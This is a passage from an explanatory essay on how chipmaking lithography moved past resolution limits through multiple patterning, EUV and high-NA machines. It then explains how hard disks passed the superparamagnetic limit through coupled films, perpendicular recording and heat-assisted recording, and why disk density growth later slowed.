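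Self-aligned double patterning needs only one critical exposure, and so avoids much of the alignment problem:

- The chipmaker prints a set of lines and coats them evenly with a thin film.
- An etch that cuts straight down removes the film from the flat surfaces and leaves it standing on both sides of each line.
- After the chipmaker dissolves the original lines, two thin walls remain for every line printed.

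The width of these walls depends on the thickness of the film, not on the light. Rothschild reports patterns made this way with an effective k1 of 0.15. Repeating the procedure quarters the original pitch, which in principle lowers the 36-nanometre limit to 9 nanometres.

The walls run in parallel stripes, so this method suits only regular patterns. Circuit designers had previously drawn whatever shapes gave the best chip, but now they had to accept layouts of parallel lines that a later exposure cuts to length. Users had similarly adapted to a shallow depth of focus earlier.

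Rothschild thought double patterning would reach 23 nanometres but considered it risky to assume that further splitting would go beyond that. He proposed printing a fine grid with two interfering beams at 157 nanometres and cutting it with other tools, a method his own laboratory had worked on. The industry mostly kept splitting instead. In EE Journal's *Whither Lithography?*, from 2014, Chris Bencher of Applied Materials called quadruple patterning "very cost-effective" for companies that had already switched to regular layouts. His employer sells the machines that deposit and etch the films, so he had reason to be positive. But according to The Fab, immersion with multiple patterning got chipmakers to the 7-nanometre generation, although by then generation names no longer matched any half-pitch on the chip.

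Chinese chipmakers have had to work without EUV machines, which export controls have kept out of the country since 2019. *中은 EUV도 막혔는데…삼성·TSMC·인텔, ASML과 '초격차'* (박 and 황, 2026) reports that they still make advanced chips by exposing layers repeatedly with older machines, but that as the process gets more complicated, it takes more time and money and yields fewer working chips. The k1 floor has therefore not stopped them, but it makes each generation more expensive to produce.

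### Why extreme ultraviolet light came years late

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) radiation has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth of the 193 nanometres used in earlier machines. The finest half-pitch that one exposure can print shrinks by a factor of only about 3.5, because EUV machines can use neither water nor lenses and production started with a numerical aperture of 0.33.

Chipmakers can't use lenses to focus extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light because every material absorbs it, including air. An EUV machine therefore works in a vacuum and focuses the light with mirrors. A plain surface reflects hardly any EUV that strikes it head-on, so mirror makers stack dozens of pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers, each pair about half a wavelength thick, so that the weak reflections from all the layers reinforce one another. A good mirror reflects about 70% of the light. That figure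 is for a single mirror, though Hogan gives it as the share of the light that reaches the target. After ten reflections, less than 3% remains (0.7¹⁰).

Losses like these require a very bright source. Resor thought source power was EUV's hardest problem and was pessimistic about it, because in 30 years of work on small plasma sources the hot plasma had always destroyed the electrodes. The eventual solution was to keep the plasma away from the hardware. According to 陳, in *英特爾前執行長坐鎮！美AI新創公司想分食艾司摩爾獨佔已久的光刻機蛋糕*, ASML's source fires a laser at falling drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second, heating them to about 500,000°C so that they emit EUV.

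It took many years to make the EUV light source bright enough. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* gives about 10 watts for the sources in ASML's demonstration machines in 2007, up to 11 watts in early test machines in 2012 and about 40 watts for a longer demonstration in 2013, though the measuring conditions differed. 陳 reports that sources in production now deliver 600 watts, enough for about 220 wafers an hour. At the same ratio of wafers to watts, the 2007 source would have been enough for about four. Resor had thought a competitive EUV machine needed to print 80 wafers an hour, and immersion machines were printing 200 by 2010.

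The masks were also difficult. An EUV mask is a layered mirror with the pattern on top. A bump on its surface shortens the light's path both on the way in and on the way out, so a bump only 3.4 nanometres high shifts the phase by half a wavelength and creates an accidental phase-shift mask. Mask makers had to produce plates almost free of such bumps. Any protective film over the mask also absorbs light in both directions. The resist had to react strongly to the little light that was left.

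Sematech had aimed to use EUV in 2007, but its director of lithography, Tony Yen, told Hogan that it might slip to 2008 or 2009. Resor thought chipmakers would probably need it by 2009. EE Journal reported in 2014 that EUV had still not arrived, and the first chips with EUV layers went on sale in 2019. The forecasts missed by about a decade, even though Resor's list of obstacles (source power, stray light, mask defects and mask protection) was largely right. This fits Ayres's view that experts can foresee the barriers but mostly get the timing wrong. In 2005 Pease considered further work on 13-nanometre light irrational, and his opinion looked reasonable for more than ten years.

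EUV might well not have survived this long. Hutcheson (2026), in *Are there no more wavelengths?*, recalls that ASML at first did not want the technology, and that most of those who did ran out of money. Multiple patterning probably helped delay EUV, because it let chipmakers keep shrinking features with older machines, but it also gave EUV a market. Each extra exposure an older machine needed raised the price a chipmaker would pay to print the same layer in a single exposure.

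### High-NA machines in 2026

ASML raised the NA again, from 0.33 to 0.55, which lowers the floor from about 10 nanometres to about 6. Larger mirrors send the light to the mask at steeper angles, so the optics have to shrink the pattern eightfold in one direction instead of the usual fourfold. With the standard 6-inch mask, each exposure covers half the usual area of 26 by 33 millimetres. Makers of large chips have to print two halves and join them, a process called stitching.

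Intel is the first company to sell processors made with high-NA EUV machines. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced in July that Intel was using them for certain layers of some Panther Lake laptop processors. In September, ASML (2026) said in a joint statement with Intel that more than a million wafers had been processed, including wafers for tests and research. Both announcements come from companies with an interest in the machines' success. The Next Web's *ASML's $400M chipmaking machine just shipped its first laptop processors* pointed out that Intel has also approved the older EUV machines for the same layers and gets matching yields from them, so Panther Lake does not need high-NA. Intel's next process, 14A, will be a harder test. In *TSMC embraces high-NA EUV*, van Gerven (2026) expects 14A to reach volume production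 in 2028.

Samsung plans to use high-NA in volume production of memory chips by 2028, according to ASML (2026). CNA's *ASML, Zeiss say next-generation chipmaking technology may be ready in 10 years* gives the same year for SK Hynix, the Korean memory maker.

TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, has waited longest to adopt high-NA EUV. It argued for years that ordinary EUV would remain cheaper, and van Gerven reports that it will not use high-NA for the two processes it has scheduled for 2029. In September 2026 TSMC committed to using high-NA from 2030 (ASML, 2026). The same announcement included a plan for 12-inch masks, which would remove the need for stitching, with a pilot line by 2031 and production by 2033.

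TSMC could wait because chipmakers can split EUV layers as well. Two exposures at an NA of 0.33 can in principle reach a half-pitch of about 5 nanometres, which is finer than one exposure at 0.55. The case for high-NA therefore rests on saving steps, as it did for the first EUV machines.

### Too few photons

Random variation in exposure is also a much bigger problem with EUV than with longer wavelengths. Light arrives in packets called photons, and an EUV photon carries about 14 times as much energy as one from a 193-nanometre laser. For the same energy per unit of area, the resist therefore receives about one-fourteenth as many photons. They land at random, so small features that should be identical receive different amounts of light.

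If a machine delivers 30 millijoules per square centimetre at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about 20 photons land on each square nanometre. If the resist absorbs a fifth of them, a hole 10 nanometres square collects about 400 on average. The random variation in a count is roughly its square root, here 20, or 5%. A hole 5 nanometres square collects about 100, with a variation of 10%.

Doubling the variation matters because a chip has billions of features and one missing connection can ruin it. Suppose a hole fails to open when it collects less than about half the photons it should. With an average of 400 photons per hole, this practically never happens, but with an average of 100, chance alone makes about one hole in 40 million fail, or some 250 on a chip with ten billion holes. In real resists, each photon also knocks loose electrons that wander a few nanometres, and the resist's molecules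 are unevenly spread. These effects generally make failures more common.

Chipmakers can reduce the noise by using more light. To halve the width of a hole while keeping the variation constant, they have to quadruple the dose, which takes four times as long with the same source. The limit therefore depends on the power of the source and how long a chipmaker will wait for each wafer. ASML showed a 1,000-watt source in the laboratory in early 2026, according to 陳, and aims for 330 wafers an hour by 2030. The two-thirds gain in power would help, but it falls well short of the fourfold increase needed to halve the width of a hole without a longer exposure.

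### Larger mirrors and shorter wavelengths

In a paper published in October 2026, ASML and its optics partner Zeiss proposed raising the NA to at least 0.75, a design known as hyper-NA. According to CNA, the machine could be ready in about ten years and would reuse the existing light source. ASML has started development but has not committed to building it. Xataka's *High-NA EUV todavía está llegando a las fábricas* gives its practical half-pitch as about 5 nanometres, compared with about 8 for high-NA. Those figures imply a k1 of roughly 0.28 for the new machine and 0.33 for the current one, so part of the promised gain depends on factories working closer to the minimum k1 than they do now.

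The formula used for the early aligners gives a depth of focus of about 62 nanometres at an NA of 0.33, 22 at 0.55 and 12 at 0.75. IT之家's *ASML & 蔡司：未来 Hyper NA EUV 光刻机主要挑战为更低的可用景深* reports that ASML and Zeiss regard the shallow depth of focus as the main difficulty and expect to need thinner resist, flatter wafers and better focus control. Thinner resist absorbs fewer photons, which increases the random variation. According to the same report, the companies ruled out an NA of 0.85 as unattractive because the machine would become much larger.

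Even a perfect mirror system in a vacuum can't have an NA above 1, so the smallest features that 13.5-nanometre light can print in a single exposure are 3.4 nanometres. Immersion can't get round this limit this time, because any liquid would absorb the light.

According to the paper, machines beyond hyper-NA would probably need a shorter wavelength, which CNA describes as still at the academic research stage. Hutcheson, an analyst who has followed the industry for decades, wrote after a lithography conference in early 2026 that the question was whether EUV would be the last wavelength. He had regarded shorter wavelengths as almost a joke but came away less sure. The American start-up xLight is developing a laser driven by a particle accelerator, and 陳 reports that it is aiming for wavelengths of 2 to 7 nanometres. At 6.7 nanometres, even an NA of 0.33 would give a resolution limit of about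 5 nanometres and keep a greater depth of focus than hyper-NA. But the layers in the mirrors would have to be half as thick, and each photon would carry twice the energy, so the same dose would contain half as many photons.

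## How did hard disks pass the superparamagnetic limit?

In 1997 three researchers at Carnegie Mellon University calculated that a hard disk could hold at most about 36 gigabits (billions of bits) per square inch, because heat would scramble data packed more tightly. Drives sold in late 2004 held 103 gigabits per square inch, and by 2015 the figure was about 1,000. The researchers were right that heat scrambles small magnets, but disk makers got past 36 gigabits by redesigning the magnetic film, standing the magnets upright and using far fewer of them for each bit.

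### How grains hold a bit

A hard disk has a thin film of magnetic metal made up of tiny crystals called grains. Each grain acts as a permanent magnet that can point either way along a preferred axis. The write head, a small electromagnet, makes a patch of neighbouring grains point the same way, and that patch holds a bit. The read head senses the field where patches pointing in opposite directions meet. In the drives of the 1990s the magnets lay flat along the track, an arrangement called longitudinal recording.

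The edge of a bit follows the outlines of the grains, so it is ragged, and the read head picks up the raggedness as noise. In *The future of magnetic data storage technology*, a 2000 IBM review, Thompson and Best compare this noise to the random arrival of photons, which is also a problem in EUV lithography. The irregularities average out better when a bit contains more grains, and designers at the time wanted a few hundred per bit. If a disk maker halves the length and width of a bit, the grains must also be half as wide, or the signal gets noisier.

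Fullerton, Margulies and colleagues (2001) report in *Advanced magnetic recording media for high-density data storage* that an IBM film for about 10 gigabits per square inch had grains averaging 13 nanometres across, and that the film in a demonstration of 35 gigabits per square inch had grains of 8.5 nanometres. A bit covers about 64,500 square nanometres at the lower density and 18,400 at the higher one, enough room for nearly 500 and about 325 grains respectively.

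### How long a grain keeps its direction

Heat constantly jostles the magnetisation of a grain. If the grain is small enough, heat alone can flip it, and a material made of such grains cannot store anything. Physicists call this behaviour superparamagnetism. The average time before a grain flips is

lifetime = t0 × exp(KV/kT)

t0 is about a nanosecond, roughly the interval between one chance to flip and the next. V is the volume of the grain, and K is the energy per unit volume that holds the magnetisation to its axis. Their product, KV, is the energy barrier that heat has to overcome. The thermal energy is kT, Boltzmann's constant times the absolute temperature, and KV/kT is the stability ratio.

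Because the ratio sits in an exponent, small changes in it make enormous differences:

| Stability ratio | Average lifetime of a grain |
|---|---|
| 60 | 3.6 billion years |
| 40.3 | 10 years |
| 30 | 3 hours |
| 20.15 | about half a second |
| 7.5 | about 2 millionths of a second |

Halving the volume of a grain that would last ten years lowers the ratio from 40.3 to 20.15, and the grain then lasts about half a second. Engineers usually cut the volume by more than half, because, as Thompson and Best explain, they scaled everything down together, including the film's thickness. Halving every dimension quadruples the areal density and cuts each grain's volume to an eighth, which would lower a ratio of 60 to 7.5.

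In theory, a grain holds its magnetization for ten years if the energy needed to flip it is 40 times the thermal energy. Richter, Lyberatos and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamic limits of magnetic recording*, put the practical minimum for this ratio at 60 or more, because drives need a margin for stray magnetic fields and other disturbances. Drives also need a margin because grains vary in size. The IEEE Magnetics Society's *Assault on Storage Density of 1 Terabit per Square Inch and Beyond* gives a spread of nearly 20% around the average for longitudinal disks. In a film with an average ratio of 60, a grain whose diameter is 20% below average has 64% of the average volume, which lowers its ratio to about 38 and its lifetime to about a year and a half.

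### The three-way conflict

Richter and colleagues describe a "trilemma" between signal quality, stability and the ability to write. A clean signal needs many small grains, which stay stable only if the material has a higher K. But a higher K also raises the field needed to reverse a grain, which is about 2K divided by the grain's magnetisation. Write heads use iron-cobalt alloys, which cannot be magnetised beyond about 2.35 tesla, and this limits the field they can apply.

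Simple algebra shows how the conflict limits density. If a bit has area A and contains N grains in a film of thickness t, each grain has a volume of at most A × t ÷ N. Requiring KV/kT to be at least 60 gives a smallest possible bit area, and the highest density is one divided by that area:

highest density = K × t ÷ (60 × N × kT)

Like the Rayleigh formula, this gives a number only once the design's values are filled in. The write head limits how large K can be, and noise sets a minimum for N. In a longitudinal disk, t must also be small, because the boundary between two bits widens as the film gets magnetically thicker. The superparamagnetic limit on density is therefore conditional on the design, though no design can change the lifetime formula behind it.

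### The forecasts, from 10 to 100 gigabits

The forecast of a limit on disk drives came from physics, as with Constant's presumptive anomaly in the piston engine. The drives themselves showed no sign of trouble in the mid-1990s. Areal density had grown by 60% a year since 1991, up from about 25% a year over the previous two decades.

Lu and Charap (1994), in *Thermal instability at 10 Gbit/in(2) magnetic recording*, simulated disks with more than ten times the recording density of those then on sale. They had to combine two methods because the times involved ranged from nanoseconds to six months, the longest period they studied. They used an equation of motion to track how the magnetisation of each grain swings round and settles in a field, which takes nanoseconds. Six months contains about 16 million billion nanoseconds, so for the slow flips caused by heat they used a Monte Carlo method,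 which draws random numbers to decide which grains flip.

Researchers did not find a sharp limit at 10 gigabits per square inch. Engineers expected disks of that density to have grains within a certain range of sizes. In a single-layer film, the recorded pattern hardly decayed with grains at the top of that range, but the decay was obvious with grains at the bottom. Splitting the film into two layers, which reduces noise, made the decay much worse.

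In *Thermal stability of recorded information at high densities*, Charap, Lu and He (1997) used the same kind of simulation to estimate the limit itself, and found an upper bound of about 36 gigabits per square inch for longitudinal recording on thin films. They stated their assumptions, so readers could see which might later fail. They based the highest usable coercivity (the field needed to reverse the film's magnetisation) on the heads available at the time, and derived the film's requirements from the signal-to-noise ratio. They also assumed, optimistically, that engineers could build a head able to resolve such small bits.

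Other estimates soon came out higher. Fullerton and colleagues (2001) cite predictions from 36 to 100 gigabits. In *SNR and density limit estimates* (2000), Neal Bertram and Mason Williams calculated limits of about 100 gigabits for longitudinal recording and, at the same signal quality, about 500 for perpendicular recording, in which the magnets stand upright.

Thompson and Best wrote the most careful forecast. They began by admitting that earlier attempts to predict the ultimate density had been "dismal failures". Experts had proposed limits of 2, 7 and 130 megabits per square inch, and the best disks of 2000 were at nearly a hundred times the highest of these. They considered the new problem more fundamental, because it came from thermodynamics and the earlier limits had come from engineering. Simple scaling would fail at about 40 gigabits, they thought, but they added that engineers had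 never followed simple scaling strictly. They listed what could still change:

- The switching field of the film could rise by a factor of two to four before the heads ran out of strength.
- Bits were about 16 times as wide as they were long, and bringing that down to about 4 would let grains be roughly twice as wide for the same noise.
- Better error-correcting codes could recover data from a noisier signal, which was worth another factor of two in density.

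With these changes, they expected longitudinal recording to reach 100 to 200 gigabits in less than five years. They predicted that progress would then slow but not end abruptly. Longitudinal drives were at 103 gigabits in 2004, about on time and at the bottom of the predicted range.

The early warning probably helped the industry. According to the Computer History Museum's 2005 timeline entry, Charap's prediction led to a 1995 workshop, sponsored by an industry consortium, where engineers recognised that perpendicular recording could reach higher densities than longitudinal recording. That gave disk makers ten years to prepare.

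### Two magnetic layers pointing opposite ways

In 2001 IBM introduced antiferromagnetically coupled media, which allowed longitudinal recording to continue past the limit. Thinning the film sharpened the boundaries between bits, but it also reduced the volume of every grain. Fullerton and colleagues at IBM found that thinning a stable film by less than half raised the estimated loss of signal over ten years above the 10% to 20% that drive designers usually accept.

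IBM's film has two magnetic layers separated by a layer of the metal ruthenium three atoms thick. At that thickness, the ruthenium couples the magnetic layers so that their magnetizations tend to point in opposite directions.

1. The write head's field is strong enough to line up both layers.
2. When the field goes away, the thinner bottom layer flips back and opposes the top one.
3. The read head senses the difference between the two layers. If the bottom layer has a quarter of the magnetic thickness of the top one, the head senses the equivalent of 0.75 units of film, although the two layers together are 1.25 units thick.

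IBM's researchers used ruthenium to couple two layers magnetised in opposite directions. The boundaries between bits depend mainly on the difference between the layers' magnetic thicknesses, while resistance to heat depends on the total amount of material, so the researchers could reduce the film's magnetic thickness without making the grains unstable. In their measurements, the coupled films lost much less signal than ordinary films of the same magnetic thickness, although they had to extrapolate to ten years from much shorter tests. The 1994 simulations had found that a second layer made things worse, because the fields between the layers tended to demagnetise the film. With the ruthenium coupling, the layers settle into opposite directions by themselves.

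Existing heads and electronics could read and write the new film without modification, which mattered in an industry with short product cycles. The hard part was depositing an even layer of ruthenium three atoms thick over a whole disk, since the two magnetic layers would point the same way wherever there was a bare patch. eWeek's *The Magic of Pixie Dust* (2001), named after the ruthenium layer's nickname, reported that IBM expected the layer to eventually allow 100 gigabits per square inch.

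Longitudinal recording did reach that density. A chart by Coufal in the IBM slides *The Future of Data Storage* shows laboratory demonstrations of 63, 106 and 130 gigabits, up from the earlier 35. The 103-gigabit drive was a Seagate desktop model. Gruener's *Toshiba launches 80 GByte 1.8" harddrive* named it as the closest competitor when Toshiba announced its first perpendicular drives. The coupled film accounts for only part of the gain, because heads and codes were improving at the same time.

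### Standing the magnets upright

Perpendicular recording is much older than the superparamagnetic forecasts. Hitachi traces it to the Danish inventor Valdemar Poulsen in the late 19th century, and IBM investigated it for one of its early disk drives. Shun-ichi Iwasaki of Tohoku University in Japan took it up in the mid-1970s. According to IEEE's *Perpendicular Magnetic Recording, 1977* (2023), his team had by then assembled the main parts of the system that drives use today: a write head with a single main pole, a cobalt-alloy film with upright magnetisation, and a soft magnetic layer underneath.

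The soft underlayer, so called because it magnetises easily and does not hold its direction afterwards, helps with writing. A longitudinal head writes with the field that leaks out beside a small gap between its two poles. With a soft underlayer, the field goes from the main pole straight down through the recording film, along the underlayer and back up to the head farther away. Fullerton and colleagues explain that the underlayer acts like a mirror image of the pole, so the film sits between two poles instead of beside a gap. Iwasaki, Nakamura and Ouchi (1979), in *Perpendicular Magnetic Recording with a Composite Anisotropy Film*, reported that an iron-nickel layer under a cobalt-chromium film made recording far more sensitive.

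*Development of Perpendicular Magnetic Recording Media*, by the Fuji Electric engineers Sakai, Takenoiri and Uwazumi, gives the field in perpendicular recording as about 1.5 times the longitudinal value, and the Computer History Museum gives it as about twice. A stronger field lets disk makers use a material with a higher K. Thompson and Best estimated that the energy stored per unit of volume could be perhaps four times higher, since it grows roughly as the square of the switching field.

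Upright magnets also allow a thicker film. In a longitudinal disk, neighbouring bits that point in opposite directions meet with like poles facing. Each bit's field disturbs the grains at the other's edge, and a thicker film makes that field stronger. In a perpendicular disk, opposite neighbours stand side by side with north next to south, so each one's field helps to hold the other in place. The film can therefore be somewhat thicker without blurring the boundary between bits, which gives each grain more volume on the same area of disk.

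Neighbouring upright bits that point in opposite directions attract each other, so they become more stable as they get closer together. Tohoku University's *Perpendicular Magnetic Recording* (2020) presents this as the main principle of the method. But upright bits that point the same way repel each other, so a long run of identical bits is the hardest pattern for a perpendicular disk to keep.

### Why it took almost thirty years

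Despite these advantages, perpendicular recording did not take over in the 1980s. Thompson and Best were still scathing about it in 2000, writing that enthusiasts had spent "millions of dollars and billions of yen" and had only scores of doctoral theses and a few thousand papers to show for it. The two methods were about equal at the densities of the time, and any company that switched would suffer a fatal delay because density was doubling every eighteen months.

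Thompson and Best thought perpendicular recording might eventually offer two to four times the density of longitudinal recording. A company that lost three years in switching would fall behind by a factor of four, cancelling even the largest gain they expected. If longitudinal recording improved more slowly, each year of delay would put the company less far behind. Fullerton and colleagues had reported growth of more than 100% a year in 2001, when drives held about 25 gigabits per square inch. Density then took a little over three years to reach Seagate's 103, which is growth of about 55% a year. Thompson and Best were right about 2000, but the approaching limit was already weakening their case.

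In April 2005 Hitachi demonstrated perpendicular recording at 230 gigabits per square inch, twice the highest longitudinal density on the market. Toshiba shipped the first perpendicular drive that August, a 1.8-inch model for music players that stored 133 gigabits per square inch (Toshiba's announcement, *Toshiba Ships First 40GB 1.8-inch Perpendicular Magnetic Recording Drive*, 2005). The Register (2005) noted that the drive was late, and that the Japanese manufacturer Showa Denko had claimed in July to be first into mass production. Toshiba's drive was only about 30% denser than Seagate's best longitudinal one. By the middle of 2006 Seagate and Hitachi were selling perpendicular drives too, and the rest of the industry followed.

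### What gave way

Each answer changed a different term in the density formula.

| Change | What forecasters had taken as given | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Antiferromagnetically coupled film | A film thin enough for sharp bits must have thin grains | Larger t |
| Soft underlayer and pole head | The write field is what longitudinal heads can supply | Larger K |
| Upright magnets | Neighbouring bits push against each other | Larger t, and less stray field to allow for |
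| Better codes, heads and films | A bit needs a few hundred grains | Smaller N |

The largest change in perpendicular recording was probably the drop in the number of grains per bit, which accounts of the technology tend to leave out. Slides from an engineering meeting, published by IEEE (2011), show about 90 grains per bit at 100 gigabits per square inch, 40 at 250, 20 at 500 and 11 at 800. Dividing the area of a bit by these counts gives roughly 65 to 73 square nanometres per grain at each density, so density rose eightfold while the spacing of the grains hardly changed. The grains may have shrunk a little within that spacing, because makers widened the nonmagnetic borders between them. Fuji Electric's perpendicular film had grains 65% as wide as conventional ones, or about 80% if the borders are included.

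So disk makers mostly stopped shrinking the grains and found ways to read a bit made of ten or twenty of them. Perpendicular recording also helped. Thompson and Best expected it to leave cleaner track edges, which suit narrow tracks and nearly square bits. Clean edges matter because most of the noise comes from the grains there. According to the slides, the number of grains per bit should ideally stay constant to preserve the signal, so disk makers had to compensate for every reduction in other ways.

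The Computer History Museum's *2014* timeline entry dates the first drive with one terabit (1,000 gigabits) per square inch, a Seagate model with partly overlapping tracks, to April 2014. Toshiba (2015) announced the same density the following February, which the museum credits to conventional perpendicular recording. One terabit is about 28 times the bound that Charap and colleagues calculated, and double Bertram and Williams's figure for perpendicular disks. *Areal density limits for perpendicular magnetic recording* (Victora, Xue and Patwari, 2002) came closest, with simulations of a specific head, underlayer and film that approached 1 terabit. Hitachi was also about right on density. In 2005 it said perpendicular recording could bring a tenfold increase over longitudinal recording within five to seven years, but the industry needed nine or ten.

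The forecasts for longitudinal recording look better. Bertram and Williams's estimate of 100 gigabits per square inch was very close to the density longitudinal drives had reached when manufacturers abandoned them, although nobody knows how much further they might have gone with continued investment. The limit on longitudinal recording was roughly real, but customers barely noticed it because they were buying capacity and didn't care which way the magnets pointed.

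Perpendicular recording still involved a trade-off between signal, stability and ease of writing, because its heads depend on how strongly iron and cobalt can be magnetised. According to a Fujitsu article, *Thermally Assisted Magnetic Recording*, older heads have difficulty writing to films that need a field of more than 10,000 oersteds, and even a perfectly designed pole head over a soft underlayer would not be expected to exceed 17,000. Manufacturers could make that gain of about 1.7 times only once. To use grains that need much stronger fields, they would have to heat the disk during writing to make the grains briefly easier to magnetise.

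## Why did hard disks then improve so slowly?

The areal density of commercial disk drives grew by 41% a year between 1957 and 2015, according to the Computer History Museum's *HDD areal density reaches 1 terabit/sq. in*. Between 2018 and 2023 it grew by 2.6% a year. Perpendicular recording had reached the limit set by the strongest field a write head can produce. Disk makers knew they could get round this limit by heating the disk while writing on it, but volume sales of drives that did this began about fifteen years later than Seagate had planned.

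### Growth by period

Laboratory demonstrations are usually years ahead of the drives on sale, so each needs its own growth rate. *The Future of Tape* (Lantz, 2024) gives both. The last column shows how long density takes to double at each rate.

| Period | What the series counts | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–1998 | Products | 55% | 1.6 years |
| 1998–2002 | Products | 108% | 11 months |
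| 2003–2009 | Products | 39% | 2.1 years |
| 2009–2018 | Products | 7.6% | 9.5 years |
| 2018–2023 | Products | 2.6% | 27 years |
| 2000–2008 | Laboratory demonstrations | 34% | 2.4 years |
| 2008–2015 | Laboratory demonstrations | 16% | 4.7 years |

Lantz manages tape storage research at IBM, and tape competes with disks for archives, so he has a reason to emphasize how little disks have improved. But the Computer History Museum's *Heat assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) finally arrives* also puts growth in single digits since about 2010. At 39% a year, density would have risen about a hundredfold between 2009 and 2023. At the rates Lantz reports, it rose 2.2 times. The 2023 drives he describes held about 1.26 terabits per square inch.

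Laboratory results suggest that hard disks improved more slowly because the physics had become harder. Improvement in laboratory demonstrations also slowed, from 34% to 16% a year, even though a demonstration doesn't have to be cheap or easy to manufacture. Reduced spending could also explain the slowdown. Christensen's disk makers saw a component stop improving because they had stopped paying to develop it, and something similar could have happened to the whole drive. Limited budgets could have slowed the laboratories too.

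Few people expected growth to fall this far. After floods in Thailand raised drive prices in 2011, many observers thought growth would soon return to its usual 30% to 40%. *Dr. Pangloss and the Road-Maps* (2013), on DSHR's Blog, argued that it would not. By then industry analysts were forecasting no more than 20%, and Seagate and Western Digital both projected about 20%, still more than twice the 7.6% that followed.

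### Why stronger fields were not available

Doubling a disk's density while changing nothing else about the film roughly doubles the field needed to write grains with the same stability ratio. But iron-cobalt heads are limited to about 2.35 tesla, and Lantz says that disk drives have reached the limit of the known materials. According to Western Digital's *The HAMR Future*, smaller bits also need smaller heads, which generally produce weaker fields.

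Engineers can lower the field needed to turn a grain without heating it, by building the grain from two joined parts, one magnetically hard and one soft. The soft part turns easily and helps to pull the hard part over. In a simple model by Richter and colleagues, this halves the field when the connection has the right strength. They estimated that practical designs could reduce it by at most a factor of three to five, because a larger reduction would require too thick a film. The most promising material for small grains, an alloy of iron and platinum, needs about 14 tesla at very low temperature and well over 10 in use.

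The 2.35-tesla cap is conditional because it applies only to the alloys people know how to make, but nobody has found a better alloy that would work in a write head.

### More disks in the same box

Customers buy disks for their capacity, which makers kept increasing by means other than raising density. The largest drives held 10 terabytes (TB, trillions of bytes) around 2014 and 26 TB in 2022, although density rose by less than half over roughly the same period.

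Much of the gain came from fitting in more disks. According to Lantz, ordinary drives had room for only about five. Manufacturers made room for more by sealing drives and filling them with helium, which is much less dense than air and causes less turbulence around the spinning disks. This allowed them to use thinner, slightly wider disks. Drives with nine disks followed, then ten and eleven. Lantz thinks there is effectively no room for more in the standard case. Each extra disk needs two more heads, and heads and disks make up most of a drive's cost, so adding disks lowers the price per terabyte much less than increasing density would.

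Disk makers also overlapped the tracks, a method called shingled recording. A write head has to be fairly wide to produce a strong field, but a read head can be narrower. The drive writes each track partly over the previous one, leaving a strip of the earlier track just wide enough to read. Western Digital's largest shingled drive holds 40 TB, against 30 TB for its conventional one, according to Blocks & Files' *Western Digital blows hard disk drive future wide open* (2026). But changing a little data means rewriting a whole zone of overlapping tracks, so users must either adapt their software or accept slower writing.

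According to the post on DSHR's Blog, optimism about heating made this choice harder. Nobody would want to rewrite operating systems for shingled drives if heated drives were only a year away and would soon make them obsolete, but if heated drives were four or five years away, the rewriting might be the only way to get even modest growth. Seagate was then projecting heated drives for the following year.

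### How heat-assisted recording works

A drive needs a grain that is hard to flip for years and easy to flip for about a nanosecond. Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) separates these two requirements by changing the temperature of the grain:

1. The manufacturer coats a glass disk with tiny grains of iron-platinum, which stay stable at room temperature even when they are very small.
2. A laser in the head shines on a minute metal structure called a near-field transducer. A lens cannot focus such light onto a patch a few tens of nanometres wide, for the same reason that lithography struggles with fine lines. The transducer concentrates the light at its tip, and the disk has to pass within a few nanometres of it, before the light spreads out again.
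3. The patch heats up towards its Curie temperature, above which a material loses its strong magnetism. For iron-platinum this is 750 kelvin, or about 477°C. Just below it, the field needed to flip a grain collapses. Richter and colleagues calculate that a head supplying 2 tesla can write a 14-tesla alloy at 99.2% of the Curie temperature, only about 6 degrees below it.
4. The head's field turns the grains the right way while they are hot.
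5. The patch moves out from under the light and cools, all in about a nanosecond. The grains become hard to flip again and keep their direction.

HAMR is a clear case of circumvention. The stability formula still applies to the cold disk, but the head no longer has to overcome a grain's full resistance.

The Computer History Museum traces the idea to a patent that engineers at the American company RCA filed in 1954. Seagate started work on it in the late 1990s and showed a prototype in 2012. The difficulties Lantz lists include confining the heat, finding lubricants and coatings that survive it, and making the laser and transducer last. An eleven-disk drive has 22 heads, each with its own laser and transducer, so a weak design for either part can fail in 22 places.

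### Roadmaps and deliveries

The industry's forecasts of HAMR were all too early.

| Forecast | Promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2008 | HAMR starts to replace perpendicular recording in about 2009 | Seagate was shipping it in volume by March 2024 |
| Seagate, 2013 | First HAMR drives in 2014 | Limited shipments from December 2020 |
| Western Digital, 2013 | HAMR drives in 2016 | Volume shipments planned for the first half of 2027 |
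| Industry consortium, 2014 | 10 terabits per square inch and 100 TB drives by 2025 | Drives of up to 44 TB in volume in March 2026 |
| Seagate, 2023 | 50 TB drives by 2026 | Customer testing planned for late 2027 |

AIwire's *Storage Roadmap Sees 100 TB Drives by ’25* reports that the consortium's forecast assumed density growth of 30% a year. The consortium expected HAMR to gain ground by 2017, and disks with one separate magnetic island per bit to arrive early in the 2020s, but no disks of that second kind are on sale. The 100 TB target was also more ambitious than it sounds, because at 10 terabits per square inch about five disks would be enough.

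Seagate (2026) announced in March that its 44 TB drives were shipping in volume to two large cloud companies. Each drive contains ten disks, according to Blocks & Files' *Seagate HAMRs out production deal for 44TB Mozaic4+ drives with hyperscaler*, so each disk holds 4.4 TB, at roughly 2 terabits per square inch. That is a large step up from 2023. HAMR made up 40% of the capacity Seagate shipped, according to *Seagate To Begin Qualification Of 50TB HDDs In Late 2027*, an account of one of the company's earnings calls.

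### Company plans for 50 TB and beyond

Seagate plans to send 50 TB drives to customers for testing in late 2027 and to ship them in 2028. In October 2026 its chief executive, Dave Mosley, said that the move from 4 TB to 5 TB per disk was going better than expected and that 6 TB should follow fairly quickly (鲍, 2026, *希捷电话会*). In the longer term, Seagate plans 100 TB drives that hold 10 TB on each of ten disks. Because the data would be spread over that many disks, the drives would need roughly half the density the consortium had promised for 2025.

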